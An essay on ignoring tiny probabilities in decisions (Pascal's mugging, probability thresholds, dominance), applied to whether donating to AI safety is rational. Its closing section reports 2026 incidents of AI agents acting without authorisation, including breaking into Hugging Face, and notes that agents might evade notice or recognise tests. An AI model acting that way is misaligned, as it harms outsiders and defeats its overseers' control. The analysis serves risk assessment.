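Monton's own minimum is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. He reached it by considering how many tails in a row he would treat as impossible, and settled on 50. The chance of 50 tails in a row is 1 in 1.1 quadrillion, which is slightly above his minimum, but he does not claim that kind of precision. Kosonen reports that Monton regards the minimum as subjective within reason. People may set different minimums, but ignoring everything below 1 in 2 would be irrational, and an astronomically small minimum would be unreasonable.

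One of his reasons is that people live only once. *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, an essay from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors, illustrates this with two bets. Bet A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning 1 million and otherwise loses 10, so its expected value is 990.01. Bet B pays 990 for certain. Over millions of rounds, A would come out slightly ahead. Someone who can bet only once will almost certainly do worse with A, and might reasonably care more about that than about the extra 0.01 in expected value.

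This reason fits charity less well. When a gift achieves nothing, the loss falls on the people another charity would have helped, and the donor's life is not ruined. Donors as a group also make many bets, so some of the long shots should succeed. That helps more in medical research, where projects succeed or fail more or less separately, than in AI, where all the donors are betting on the same future and a catastrophe would leave no chance to try again.

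The philosopher Nicholas Smith makes the weaker claim that a rational person may, but need not, ignore small enough probabilities. His example is the Pasadena game, which is related to the St. Petersburg game and has no unique expected value. A player can still set a sensible price for it by leaving out the least probable results. Smith, as quoted by Rethink Priorities, describes this as treating their probabilities as zero "for purposes of making the decision at hand", so the player need not believe that those results are impossible.

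If Smith is right, Shivani, the donor with $10,000, may decline to give to AI safety because her chance of making a difference is too small, but her neighbour may rationally give to it. A critic who wants to show that AI-risk donors are irrational therefore needs Monton's stronger view, that people must ignore such small chances. A defender who wants to show that everyone ought to donate has to argue against both views.

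In the St. Petersburg game, the player's choice of minimum hardly matters. Each further toss halves the probability and adds half a coin, so a minimum a thousand times lower adds only about 5 coins to the price. Condorcet's figure makes the game worth 8½ coins and Monton's makes it worth 25. In a version that Rethink Priorities describes, which starts at $2 instead of 1 coin, even a minimum of 1 in 10³⁰ gives a price of only $99. Bernoulli could therefore leave the minimum vague and still explain why nobody pays a fortune to play. The choice matters more for a donor, because a small change in the minimum can decide whether an entire cause counts.

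The economist Reinhard Selten thought it acceptable to treat very small probabilities as zero, but Hey and colleagues quote his remark that there is usually no good theoretical reason to specify a probability as 10⁻⁵ rather than 10⁻¹⁰. On the cautious estimate, Shivani's chance of preventing an AI catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁰. This would meet a minimum of 10⁻¹⁰ but fall short of a minimum of 10⁻⁵ by a factor of 100,000.

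### One in a million

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the source of the earlier voting example, proposes a threshold of one in a million. The essay argues that the Pascal's mugging objection does not apply to probabilities above that figure. Below it, the objection may or may not apply, and the essay suggests only that something might change by the time the probability reaches 10⁻⁶⁰. Unlike Monton, the essay does not recommend ignoring probabilities below its threshold.

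Sensible people already work to reduce risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, so the risk of a failure on a typical flight is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Airliners can fly and land on the remaining engine, and pilots rehearse the emergency in simulators and plan for it before each take-off. The essay estimates that fewer than 1 flight in a million ends in a fatal crash caused by engine failure. Most people admire pilots for these precautions.

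The example supports a lower minimum than the one the essay proposes. One in a million is a limit on the risk that remains when all the precautions are in place. A pilot who skips one briefing would probably still land safely, so the briefing may prevent far less than one crash in a million flights. If it is still worth doing, people accept a probability of making a difference well below the proposed minimum, at least when the precaution takes little time or money.

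Voting and asteroid defence are also hard to reconcile with a minimum of one in a million. In an electorate much larger than 10 million, each voter has less than a one in a million chance of deciding even a close election. The essay puts the chance of a planet-killing asteroid collision at between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million per century, and Kosonen's figure for extinction was 1 in 15 billion. Public approval of asteroid defence is therefore evidence for a minimum below one in a million, unless that approval mostly concerns smaller asteroids, which are far more common and could still destroy a city.

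The essay responds to such cases by amending the rule so that a risk reduction only has to reach one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it up. Crossing a road without looking might carry an 8 in a million chance of injury. Doing this once a day for a year carries a chance of about 1 in 350, and if a whole country did it, many more people would be hurt. Almost any danger looks negligible if it is divided finely enough, so the amended rule allows people to judge the habit instead of the single crossing.

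With the amendment, AI safety passes easily, because Shivani's gift could be part of $1 billion in funding that reduces the risk by 1 in 100,000 even on the cautious estimate. The search for the remaining large asteroids still fails when judged as a whole, and so does the stranger's offer to fix God's coin. The main question is then what counts as a reasonable slice, which the amendment leaves to judgment.

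### A minimum that falls as the harm grows

Buffon, Condorcet and Monton each set a single minimum probability for all kinds of outcome. In *Big bang, low bar*, the minimum instead falls as the possible harm grows, a principle that the philosopher Huw Price first developed with Matthew Connolly. Monton's position is directly opposed to this principle, because he discounts small probabilities regardless of the utilities.

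Some institutions already decide how much evidence is enough by considering which mistake would be more serious, as Price proposes. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who notes that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Criminal courts do the reverse and let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before, engineers at the booster rocket supplier had warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while the agency's engineers put the actual risk nearer 1 in 100. The managers' figure is below Buffon's minimum of 1 in 10,000, so they could have ignored the danger, but the engineers' figure is well above it. When estimates differ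 by a factor of 1,000, which one people believe can matter more than which minimum they set.

For AI, Price bases his limit on commercial aviation. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly 1 in 10 million per flight. He calls this a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. If the cautious estimate of 0.1 percent is right, the risk from AI is 10,000 times that bound.

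His own principle implies a much lower limit, because a plane crash does not kill everyone. Price gives no formula, but a simple one would keep the expected number of deaths the same. If a serious accident kills 100 people, a risk of 1 in 10 million means 0.00001 expected deaths per flight. For a catastrophe that kills 8 billion people, the equivalent risk is 1 in 800 trillion. That happens to be close to Monton's figure, but unlike Monton's minimum, this limit would fall as the threatened harm grew. If the catastrophe also prevented the lives of 12 trillion future people, the limit would drop to about 1 in a quintillion (10⁻¹⁸), which is low enough to include a story as improbable as the one Bostrom's mugger tells.

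Price acknowledges the objection that people could then forbid almost anything by claiming it risked a large enough disaster. He answers that any practical response has to rely on the expertise of the people who raise the concern, and that the objection doesn't matter for AI because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. The appeal to expertise helps, since Bostrom's mugger has none. The second answer concerns only the baseline risk. It supports his complaint about commentators who dismiss the danger, because they could safely do so only if they were almost certain they were right.

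A limit like the one for aviation also serves a different purpose from Bernoulli's minimum. It sets the safety standard that people who create a danger must meet. An AI company whose system carried a 1 in 1,000 risk of killing everyone would not meet that standard, whether or not any outside donor could reduce the risk.

### The minimums applied to AI

Anyone who sets a minimum probability must also specify what it applies to. Kosonen discusses a version called Tail Discounting, which ranks all possible futures from worst to best and ignores the extremes at both ends. Suppose a donor uses Buffon's minimum of 1 in 10,000 and believes there is a 10 percent chance of a future worse than extinction, a 0.1 percent chance of extinction, and otherwise a better future. Extinction is then far from both ends of the ranking, so the donor does not ignore it, and a gift that reduces its probability by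 1 in 10 billion counts in full.

Bostrom's mugger fails this test, because his thousand quadrillion happy days are at the extreme good end. But Balfour's brewery story passes, as the donation does, because it offers a tiny reduction in the chance of ordinary extinction. Kosonen also describes a variant that ranks the differences between acting and doing nothing, and ignores the largest gains and losses if they are improbable enough. That variant excludes both the brewery and the donation.

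The table takes the simpler approach and compares each minimum with two probabilities. One is the baseline risk, either 0.1 percent or 10 percent. The other is the chance that $10,000 prevents the catastrophe, which is 1 in 10 billion at the lower baseline and 1 in 100 million at the higher one. The table treats every minimum as a cut-off, although some were meant as something else, and ignores the periods they originally applied to.

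| Minimum | Where it comes from | Baseline risk of AI catastrophe | $10,000 for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 32 | Bernoulli, from a player who will not pay 20 coins | Passes at 10%, fails at 0.1% | Fails |
| 1 in 10,000 | Buffon, the chance that a man of 56 dies today | Passes | Fails |
| 1 in 100,000 | NASA managers' target for a shuttle launch | Passes | Fails |
| 1 in 144,768 | Condorcet, the difference between two daily death rates | Passes | Fails |
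| 1 in 1 million | Forum essay, from aviation, voting and asteroids | Passes | Fails alone, passes as part of $1 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | Price, from serious accidents per flight | Passes | Fails |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion | Monton, from about 50 tails in a row | Passes | Passes |

Larger gifts meet more of the minimums. At a baseline of 10 percent, a gift must be about $7 million to meet Condorcet's minimum and $100 million to meet Buffon's. Five cents meets Monton's minimum even at the lower baseline.

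Monton's minimum is also the only one in the table low enough to admit the $10,000 donation. It excludes Bostrom's mugger, at 1 in 10 quadrillion, but not every mugging. Balfour's Pascal gave the brewery story a probability of 1 in a quadrillion, which is twice Monton's minimum, and the probability of the stranger's offer to fix God's coin, 0.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, exactly equals it.

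## Tests that use evidence and limits instead of a fixed cut-off

A fixed minimum treats two almost identical probabilities differently if they fall on opposite sides of it, and people can push most dangers below it by dividing them finely enough. Some philosophers and grant-makers have looked for other tests, which either depend on how well the evidence supports a probability or limit how much an enormous payoff can count.

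### Shrinking estimates that lack support

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued in 2011 that donors should not take cost-effectiveness estimates at face value, even unbiased ones. A donor already knows roughly how much good projects of a given kind tend to do, and should combine that knowledge with the new estimate, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. Suppose the prior knowledge follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean m and spread s, and the estimate is x with a typical error of e. The adjusted value is then

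(m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

With m = 0 and s = 1, this simplifies to x / (1 + e²). An estimate of 10 with an error of 1 becomes 5. When a claim has almost no support, its error may be as large as the claim itself, and the adjustment is much harsher:

| Estimate, with an equally large error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 0.000001 |

Bostrom's mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days and offers only his word as evidence. On this scale, with one happy day as the unit, his promise is worth about 10⁻¹⁸ of a happy day, and a larger promise would be worth even less. Pascal therefore has a reason to doubt the promise more as it grows.

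AI safety can fail the same test. In an earlier example, it seemed 20 times as cost-effective as health charities. If a health charity does 1 unit of good per dollar, the estimate for AI safety is 20. With the prior mean still at 0, the prior spread at 1 and an error of 20 in the estimate, the adjusted value is 0.05, so the donor should choose the health charity. AI safety is the better choice only if the error is below about 4.4. But the result also depends on how much the donor thinks projects vary. If the prior spread is 10 instead of 1, the same estimate and error give an adjusted value of 4, and the donor should choose AI safety.

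The usual reply to Karnofsky is that a normal prior makes exceptional projects far too improbable. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the chance that a project is worth 10 or more is about 1 in 10²³. Yet childhood vaccination in the 2000s saved lives for about a tenth of what the best programmes cost now, and a donor with that prior would have found such an opportunity almost impossible to believe in.

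A prior with fatter tails gives extreme values more probability. The Cauchy distribution resembles a normal curve in the middle, but with a scale of 1 it puts the chance of a value above 1,000 at about 1 in 3,100. Under this prior, a claim of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 and a claim of 1 trillion with an error of 1 trillion both have an adjusted value of about 0.95, so bigger unsupported claims no longer count for less. If the tails are fatter still, bigger claims count for more, and the mugger can win again by raising his offer.

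The adjustment is also appropriate only for raw estimates. A researcher who puts the risk from AI at 10 percent may already have considered how often past alarms proved false. If so, a donor who lowers the estimate for the same reason counts those false alarms twice.

### What the evidence can tell apart from zero

Rethink Priorities points out that ignoring tiny probabilities has much the same effect as Karnofsky's adjustment, but is more abrupt. Its essay defends the practice only for probabilities that reflect ignorance about how the world works, and leaves open whether anyone should ignore a tiny probability that is known.

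On a fair American roulette wheel, the chance of red is 18 in 38, or 47.4 percent. A player at an unfamiliar casino might think the wheel is equally likely to be fair or rigged to land only on black. The player's probability of red is then 23.7 percent. That figure reflects the player's uncertainty about the wheel, since neither a fair wheel nor a rigged one would produce red at that rate.

Evidence also limits how finely we can distinguish probabilities. A weather forecaster may be able to distinguish a 10 percent chance of rain from a 30 percent chance, but not 11 percent from 12. Rethink Priorities argues that if the evidence only places a probability somewhere in a range, nobody has to base decisions on finer differences within that range. On this view, a person may treat 0.50001 as 0.5, and may treat a tiny probability as zero if the evidence cannot distinguish it from zero.

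Monton used a second mugger to show how little people know about tiny probabilities. Suppose a mugger asks for your wallet, which contains $1, and promises to return $1 billion. You put the chance that he will do so at 1 in a billion. But if you refuse, another mugger might come along and offer $2 billion. If the chance of that is above 1 in 2 billion, you should keep the wallet for him. Nobody can judge whether it is 1 in 1.9 billion or 1 in 2.1 billion, and there are countless similar stories. Monton concludes that people should ignore all such stories, and adds that a life-changing decision should not depend on tiny adjustments to these guesses.

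The philosopher Richard Chappell tests whether a small probability has a robust basis. In his example, an asteroid is about to hit Earth, and a billion people can each fire a missile with an independent 1 in a billion chance of deflecting it. If everyone fires, the chance that at least one missile succeeds is about 63 percent. If everyone ignores chances below 1 in 100 million, nobody fires. Each missile's chance is tiny but has a robust basis, because people understand how a missile could deflect an asteroid. With the mugger, Chappell says, a single act "doesn’t even make a definite probabilistic difference", because in all likelihood no mechanism connects the wallet to the reward.

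A donation to AI safety could resemble either case. Shivani's 1 in 100 million chance, at a baseline risk of 10 percent, comes from dividing the assumed effect of $1 billion by 100,000. The division adds no uncertainty about how the world works, so the comparison depends on whether the evidence can distinguish the effect of the whole $1 billion from zero. It can if the plausible effects range from removing 0.1 percent of the risk to removing 2 percent, and Shivani's share then has a basis like the missile's. But if the range runs from adding 0.5 percent to removing 2 percent, it includes zero, and she may be able to ignore the effect under Rethink Priorities' argument.

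This approach replaces the arbitrary minimum with limits set by the evidence, but some arbitrary choices remain. Someone might be 75 percent confident that the chance of a second mugger is above 1 in 2 billion, and Rethink Priorities acknowledges that nothing settles whether this is enough uncertainty to justify ignoring him. It also notes a risk that the approach would let people ignore almost anything. A theory on which every event is fixed in advance gives most events a probability of exactly zero, and if people always give such theories some credence, zero will often lie within the plausible range.

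Practical consequences also affect the answer. Suppose the evidence puts a missile's chance of success anywhere between zero and 1 in 900 million. Rethink Priorities thinks there is good reason to use one of the higher figures, because wasting a missile is much less bad than missing a chance to save humanity. A mugger could use the same reasoning by threatening an enormous loss. The essay's defence is to look for unlikely dangers in launching the missile, such as a 1 in 5 billion chance that terrorists steal it and direct the asteroid towards Earth. When every option risks a serious error, ignoring all the tiny chances again seems reasonable. Whether a donor may ignore a small probability therefore depends partly on how many rival possibilities the donor has thought of.

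### Outcomes that would need explaining

Nicholas Smith argued that people may ignore sufficiently improbable outcomes. Another philosopher, Martin Smith, argues in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022) that they may ignore abnormal outcomes, whatever their probability. An outcome is abnormal if it would call for a special explanation. If a bus trip that normally takes 20 minutes takes an hour, something must have gone wrong, such as a breakdown or a road closure. A particular ticket winning a fair lottery with a million tickets is improbable but needs no special explanation, because one of them had to win.

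The procedure gives each possible outcome of an action a grade of abnormality. Normal outcomes have grade 0, and outcomes with higher grades need more explanation. The decision-maker leaves out all outcomes above a chosen grade and keeps the rest, regardless of their probabilities. They then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 and calculate expected value as usual.

Martin Smith's main example compares two ways to get painkillers for a friend's headache. One is to drive to the pharmacy, with a small risk of killing someone, which most drivers ignore. The other is to enter an innocent person in a lottery in which they die if a single marked ticket is drawn. With enough tickets, the lottery is less likely to kill anyone than the drive, but hardly anyone would think it acceptable to ignore its risk. A fatal crash would need an explanation, such as failed brakes, while the marked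 ticket could come up as easily as any other. The rule therefore allows people to ignore the risk of a crash but not the risk of a death in the lottery.

The rule also prevents people from dividing a danger into parts small enough to ignore. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 houses of a certain kind have asbestos in the walls, half of them blue asbestos and half brown. A person who ignores risks below 1 in 15,000 must consider the risk of asbestos as a whole, but may ignore each colour, at 1 in 20,000, and drill into the wall. Under Smith's rule, the grade of "blue or brown" equals the lower of the two separate grades, so if asbestos as a whole is normal enough to matter, at least one of the colours is too.

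In Smith's example, a mugger says he can order a nuclear strike that will kill billions of people, and will do so unless the decision-maker hands over a wallet. At a probability of 1 in a billion, keeping the wallet leads to several deaths in expectation. But it would take an extraordinary explanation for a stranger in the street to have that power and use it over a wallet. If the decision-maker sets the permitted grade below that of the stranger's story, the calculation excludes the threat, however many victims the mugger claims. Smith does not say where to set the grade, and he leaves open whether a person who prefers to count every outcome may still hand over the wallet.

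The rule gives a less clear result for AI. If an AI catastrophe would be normal given the evidence, it stays in the calculation, and the small reduction in its probability from a donation may stay in too. A donor who divides the outcomes more finely can still ask whether it would be abnormal for this particular donation to make the difference. If many similar projects each have a modest chance of producing the decisive advance, that would not necessarily be abnormal, since one project could succeed as easily as another. Balfour's brewery, by contrast, has no comparable rivals, and its story depends on a secret plague and an unpaid electricity bill.

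Smith describes a problem with his rule that he leaves unsolved. After an earthquake, 20 supports hold up a damaged roof, which will collapse if any one of them fails. Engineers have tested every support, so any failure would be abnormal, and a collapse would be at least as abnormal as the least abnormal failure. The rule could therefore allow someone to move in without considering a collapse, even though the chance of one is 18 percent if each support independently has a 1 percent chance of failing. An AI catastrophe could also have many possible causes, each needing a special explanation, and the rule might let people ignore all of them even if the total risk was high.

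### Stochastic dominance and background uncertainty

In *Exceeding Expectations* (2019), the philosopher Christian Tarsney derives a threshold from stochastic dominance, a principle that hardly anyone disputes. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. Both have a 50 percent chance of paying at least $1, but only the tails ticket can pay $2, so it dominates. Tarsney proposes that a choice is rational as long as no other available option dominates it.

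On its own, this rule requires very little. It allows someone to prefer a 51 percent chance of saving 10 lives to a 50 percent chance of saving 1,000. It becomes much stricter for people who care about the total value in the world and are uncertain how much value exists regardless of what they choose, which Tarsney calls background uncertainty.

He illustrates it with Methuselah, the only sentient being in the universe, who has to choose between 100 happy years for certain and a 10 percent chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. Now suppose a box will afterwards add a random number of happy or unhappy years, quite possibly thousands. The sure option no longer guarantees 100 happy years, and the gamble gives Methuselah a better chance of ending up with at least 100. If the box's numbers vary widely enough, the gamble also gives him a better chance of reaching any other total, so it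 dominates.

A gamble with equal chances of saving two lives and causing one death illustrates the reason. Saving two lives lifts the total value of the world to a given target if the background value was up to two lives short, while causing one death takes the total below the target if the background value had exceeded it by less than one life. When the background value is about equally likely to lie just above or just below the target, the gamble is about twice as likely to help as to hurt. To dominate doing nothing, the gamble must be more likely to help than to hurt at every possible target, which requires a wide background distribution whose tails do not thin out too quickly.

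Tarsney calculates how closely the rule then follows expected value. He assumes a 95 percent chance that the background lies within 500 lives of the middle, and considers gambles with a 50 percent chance of causing one death.

| Possible benefit | Expected value favours the gamble if the chance of the benefit is above | Dominance requires the gamble if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 lives saved | 25% | 25.2% |
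| 2,000 lives saved | 0.025% | 0.3% |

For the ordinary gamble, the two rules almost agree. For the long shot, dominance requires a probability about 12 times as high.

Tarsney then compares saving one life for certain with a tiny chance of securing an astronomically large future. The long shot can dominate only if its probability is above roughly 1/w, where w is the width, in lives, of the narrowest range that has a 50% chance of containing the background value. He thinks w should be at least a billion for anyone unsure how much value the universe contains, so the threshold is about 1 in a billion or less. Below that threshold, a person may choose the certain life, however large the long shot's payoff. A payoff of 10⁵² lives gives almost the same threshold as an infinite one.

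Unlike the minimums of Buffon or Monton, the threshold depends on what the money could do elsewhere. Suppose w is exactly a billion and the background has the shape Tarsney uses in his examples. Shivani's $10,000 would save 2.5 lives for certain through the malaria charity, so her threshold is about 1 in 290 million. With a 10 percent baseline risk, her chance of preventing an AI catastrophe is 1 in 100 million, which is above the threshold, so she must give to AI safety. If the baseline is 0.1 percent, her chance falls to 1 in 10 billion, below the threshold, and she may choose either.

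For a budget of $1 billion, the number of lives saved for certain and the chance of preventing a catastrophe are both 100,000 times as large as for Shivani's share. The threshold rises to about 1 in 2,900. The chance of success is above it at the higher baseline (1 in 1,000) and below it at the lower one (1 in 100,000). The verdict is the same for Shivani's share, so Kosonen's each-we dilemma does not arise here.

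However, a large enough w can require people to give in to a mugger. In Bostrom's example, Pascal would give up one happy day by handing over his wallet, in return for a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of 10¹⁸ days. At 20,000 days to a life, he may keep the wallet if w is a billion lives, but he must hand it over if w is more than about 700 billion. Tarsney's argument suggests that w may be far larger than that, because the observable universe contains at least 200 billion galaxies, the universe as a whole is larger, and cosmologists know of no upper limit to its size if it is finite. Tarsney thinks that if dominance turns out to require some gambles that look like muggings, people have discovered a strong reason to take them.

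The result also depends on the tails of the background distribution and on the assumption that the background does not vary with the donor's choice. An infinite universe would require a separate way to compare infinite amounts of value. *Infinite Ethics 101* (2022) supports stochastic dominance as a backup for cases where expected values fail, but calls it absurd to say that whenever neither option dominates, neither is more rational. Someone who wants a reason to reject the mugger, not just permission, will have the same objection.

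### Ceilings on value and penalties for influence

A ceiling on value blocks the mugger more directly. Suppose n lives have a value of C × n / (n + C), where C is the ceiling. Small numbers of lives then count almost in full, but no number is worth more than C. If C is 10 billion, the expected value of the offer made by Bostrom's mugger is at most 10 billion × 10⁻¹⁶, or one millionth of a life. That is about half an hour of life, which is too little for Pascal to hand over his wallet.

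Shivani's donation still passes if the baseline risk is 10 percent. The eight billion people alive today count as about 4.4 billion lives on this scale, so a 1 in 100 million chance of saving them is worth 44 lives, compared with 2.5 for the malaria charity. At a baseline of 0.1 percent, the donation is worth only 0.44 lives. But if the ceiling C is a quadrillion, the mugger's offer is worth about 95 happy days, and Pascal should pay. The choice of ceiling therefore needs as much justification as the choice of a minimum probability.

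Under a ceiling, equally bad harms also count for different amounts. In a note, Smith imagines that one person's headache counts as 1, the next person's as ½, the next as ¼ and so on. The total never reaches 2, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death that counts as 2 or more. But relieving the first headache is then worth more than relieving the tenth, although both are equally painful.

If the ceiling applies to the total value of history, an extra life is worth less when more people have already lived good lives. A donor's choice today could then depend on how many people lived happily thousands of years ago. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson counts this dependence on remote events, including some in ancient Egypt, among the costs of avoiding fanaticism (*In Defense of Fanaticism*, 2020).

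A commenter on Kosonen's essay *introduction to expected value fanaticism* suggested ignoring everything the choice does not affect and applying the ceiling only to the difference between the options. Egypt then no longer affects the choice, but the commenter conceded that the method violates stochastic dominance. To see why, suppose that three situations are equally likely. Charity A saves 0, 1 and 2 people in them respectively, and charity B saves 1, 2 and 0. Both have the same chance of saving each number. B saves one more person than A in two situations and two fewer in the third. If a difference of one counts as 1 and a difference of two as only 1.5, B's advantages total 2 and A's total 1.5, so the method favours B. It would still favour B if A were very slightly better in every situation, even though A would then stochastically dominate B.

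Tarsney (2023) later argued in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that completely rejecting fanaticism means giving up at least one of three very plausible principles: that preferences should not run in a circle, that people should respect a minimal form of dominance, and that any outcome could be better or worse. He recommends an intermediate position, in which a person may have no settled preference between a sure good and a tiny chance of a much greater one.

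In response to Yudkowsky's original puzzle, the economist Robin Hanson suggested a penalty on influence, which lowers the probability instead of the payoff. If the fate of N people depends on one person, very few of them can be in that position, so the claim that you are in it should start with a probability of about 1/N. The expected number of lives at stake is then about N × 1/N = 1, and the mugger gains nothing by adding more victims.

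The penalty can become too strong for evidence to overcome. If N is 10⁵⁰, someone who sees evidence a trillion times more likely if the story is true than if it is false will still give the story a probability of about 10⁻³⁸. For Yudkowsky's 3^^^^3 people, no evidence that a human being could take in would make a noticeable difference, even if the story were true.

For AI risk, the penalty is milder because a whole generation shares the influence. Suppose that 10¹⁶ future lives depend on the eight billion people alive now. The chance that a randomly chosen person belongs to the deciding generation is a little under 1 in a million. To raise that probability to 10 percent, a person needs evidence that is about 140,000 times more likely if they belong to that generation than if they don't. Knowing that companies are now building advanced AI could plausibly provide much of that evidence, since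 it places the person in an unusual period of history. The penalty is far more severe for someone who claims that humanity's future depends on their donation alone.

### Bounds on probability and impact

Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, says that anyone acting on the product of a small probability p and a large impact I should first have a confident lower bound on p and an upper bound on I, and should look for other hypotheses for which p × I is as large or larger. Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, had earlier criticised the safety case for particle colliders. Some people had feared that a collider might create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth, and physicists had argued that this was very unlikely. Kent replied that an upper bound of 2 in 100,000 on the probability still allowed for about 100,000 expected deaths among people now alive.

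Someone who wants to run a dangerous experiment needs an upper bound on its risk, while someone who wants money to prevent a catastrophe needs a lower bound on how much the money would reduce the risk. The claim that the risk from AI might be as high as 50 percent is therefore a good reason for an AI company to be careful but weak support for a grant.

The mugger fails all of Kent's demands. Nobody can defend a lower bound above zero for the probability of his story, he can raise the claimed impact at will, and a search turns up the second mugger and countless others. The search also guards against the million invented dangers that would together have received $2 billion a year under a formula based on neglect. A funder who compares them can see that the evidence supports none of them better than the rest.

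Kent applies the demands to his own hypothesis that new physics beyond quantum theory might make computers, and therefore AI, much more powerful. He puts the probability that new kinds of measurement would do this in the medium term at 1 percent. He says that research would be worth supporting even if his probabilities were 1,000 times too high, unless concerns about Pascal's mugging greatly reduce the effective impact. But his table gives single estimates, not lower bounds, and he admits that he has no definitive answers to the questions his test raises.

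For AI risk, the impact has a natural upper bound if donors count only the eight billion people now alive. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious baseline of 0.1 percent can serve as a lower bound on the risk, but they said only that $1 billion would plausibly remove 1 percent of it. Even if a donor accepts that 1 percent as a lower bound, the resulting reduction in risk is below the donor's break-even probability, though not the government's. A donor who wants to pass Kent's test without counting future people therefore needs a better-supported lower bound on the baseline risk or on the effect of the money.

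### What the 2026 incidents add

Until recently, nearly all the evidence that AI systems might escape human control came from theory, laboratory tests and expert judgement. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents acted without authorisation outside such tests or beyond their intended limits. In one of them, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. These incidents show that capable agents sometimes do things their developers neither asked for nor permitted, and can harm outsiders by doing so.

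These incidents are evidence that AI systems can take unauthorised action, so a sceptic can no longer treat it as a mere story, like the mugger's magic powers. In Chappell's terms, one part of the mechanism now has a robust basis. On Martin Smith's account, it is now harder to call such behaviour abnormal, although each incident may still have had a special cause, such as a badly configured test.

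We cannot estimate the frequency of extinction from the incidents, because none of them came close to causing it. A catastrophe would also require the agents to gain enough power to do irreversible harm, and people to fail to stop them in time. Suppose someone thought there was a 50 percent chance that agents would act without authorisation, and a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if they did. Once they are certain of the first step, their estimate of the total risk through this route rises from 10 to 20 percent. If they had already put the first step at 90 percent, the total rises only from 18 to 20 percent.

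The incidents may also change the estimate for the later steps, but the direction is unclear. People discovered these agents and intervened, which suggests that some controls work. But they discovered at least some of the agents only after the damage, and an agent that nobody noticed would not appear in the record.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about the size of the risk. If the risk were 5 percent a year, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would still be 60 percent. If it were 0.1 percent a year, the chance would be 99 percent. Ten safe years are therefore less than twice as likely at the lower risk, which is too small a difference to settle a disagreement between people whose estimates differ fiftyfold. The evidence that the risk is well above zero comes mainly from arguments about how AI systems behave as they become more capable, and from the judgement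 of people who study those systems.

Grant-makers also need evidence that their money reduces the risk. The incidents don't provide this directly, but they give researchers real failures to reproduce and measure. Suppose that agents exceed their permissions in 10 percent of 1,000 test runs, and in 5 percent of another 1,000 after researchers add a safeguard. A difference that large is very unlikely to be chance, so researchers can distinguish the safeguard's effect from zero. A funder would still have to judge whether the safeguard would work on more capable agents that might recognise the test, and how much of the risk of catastrophe comes from the failures it prevents.
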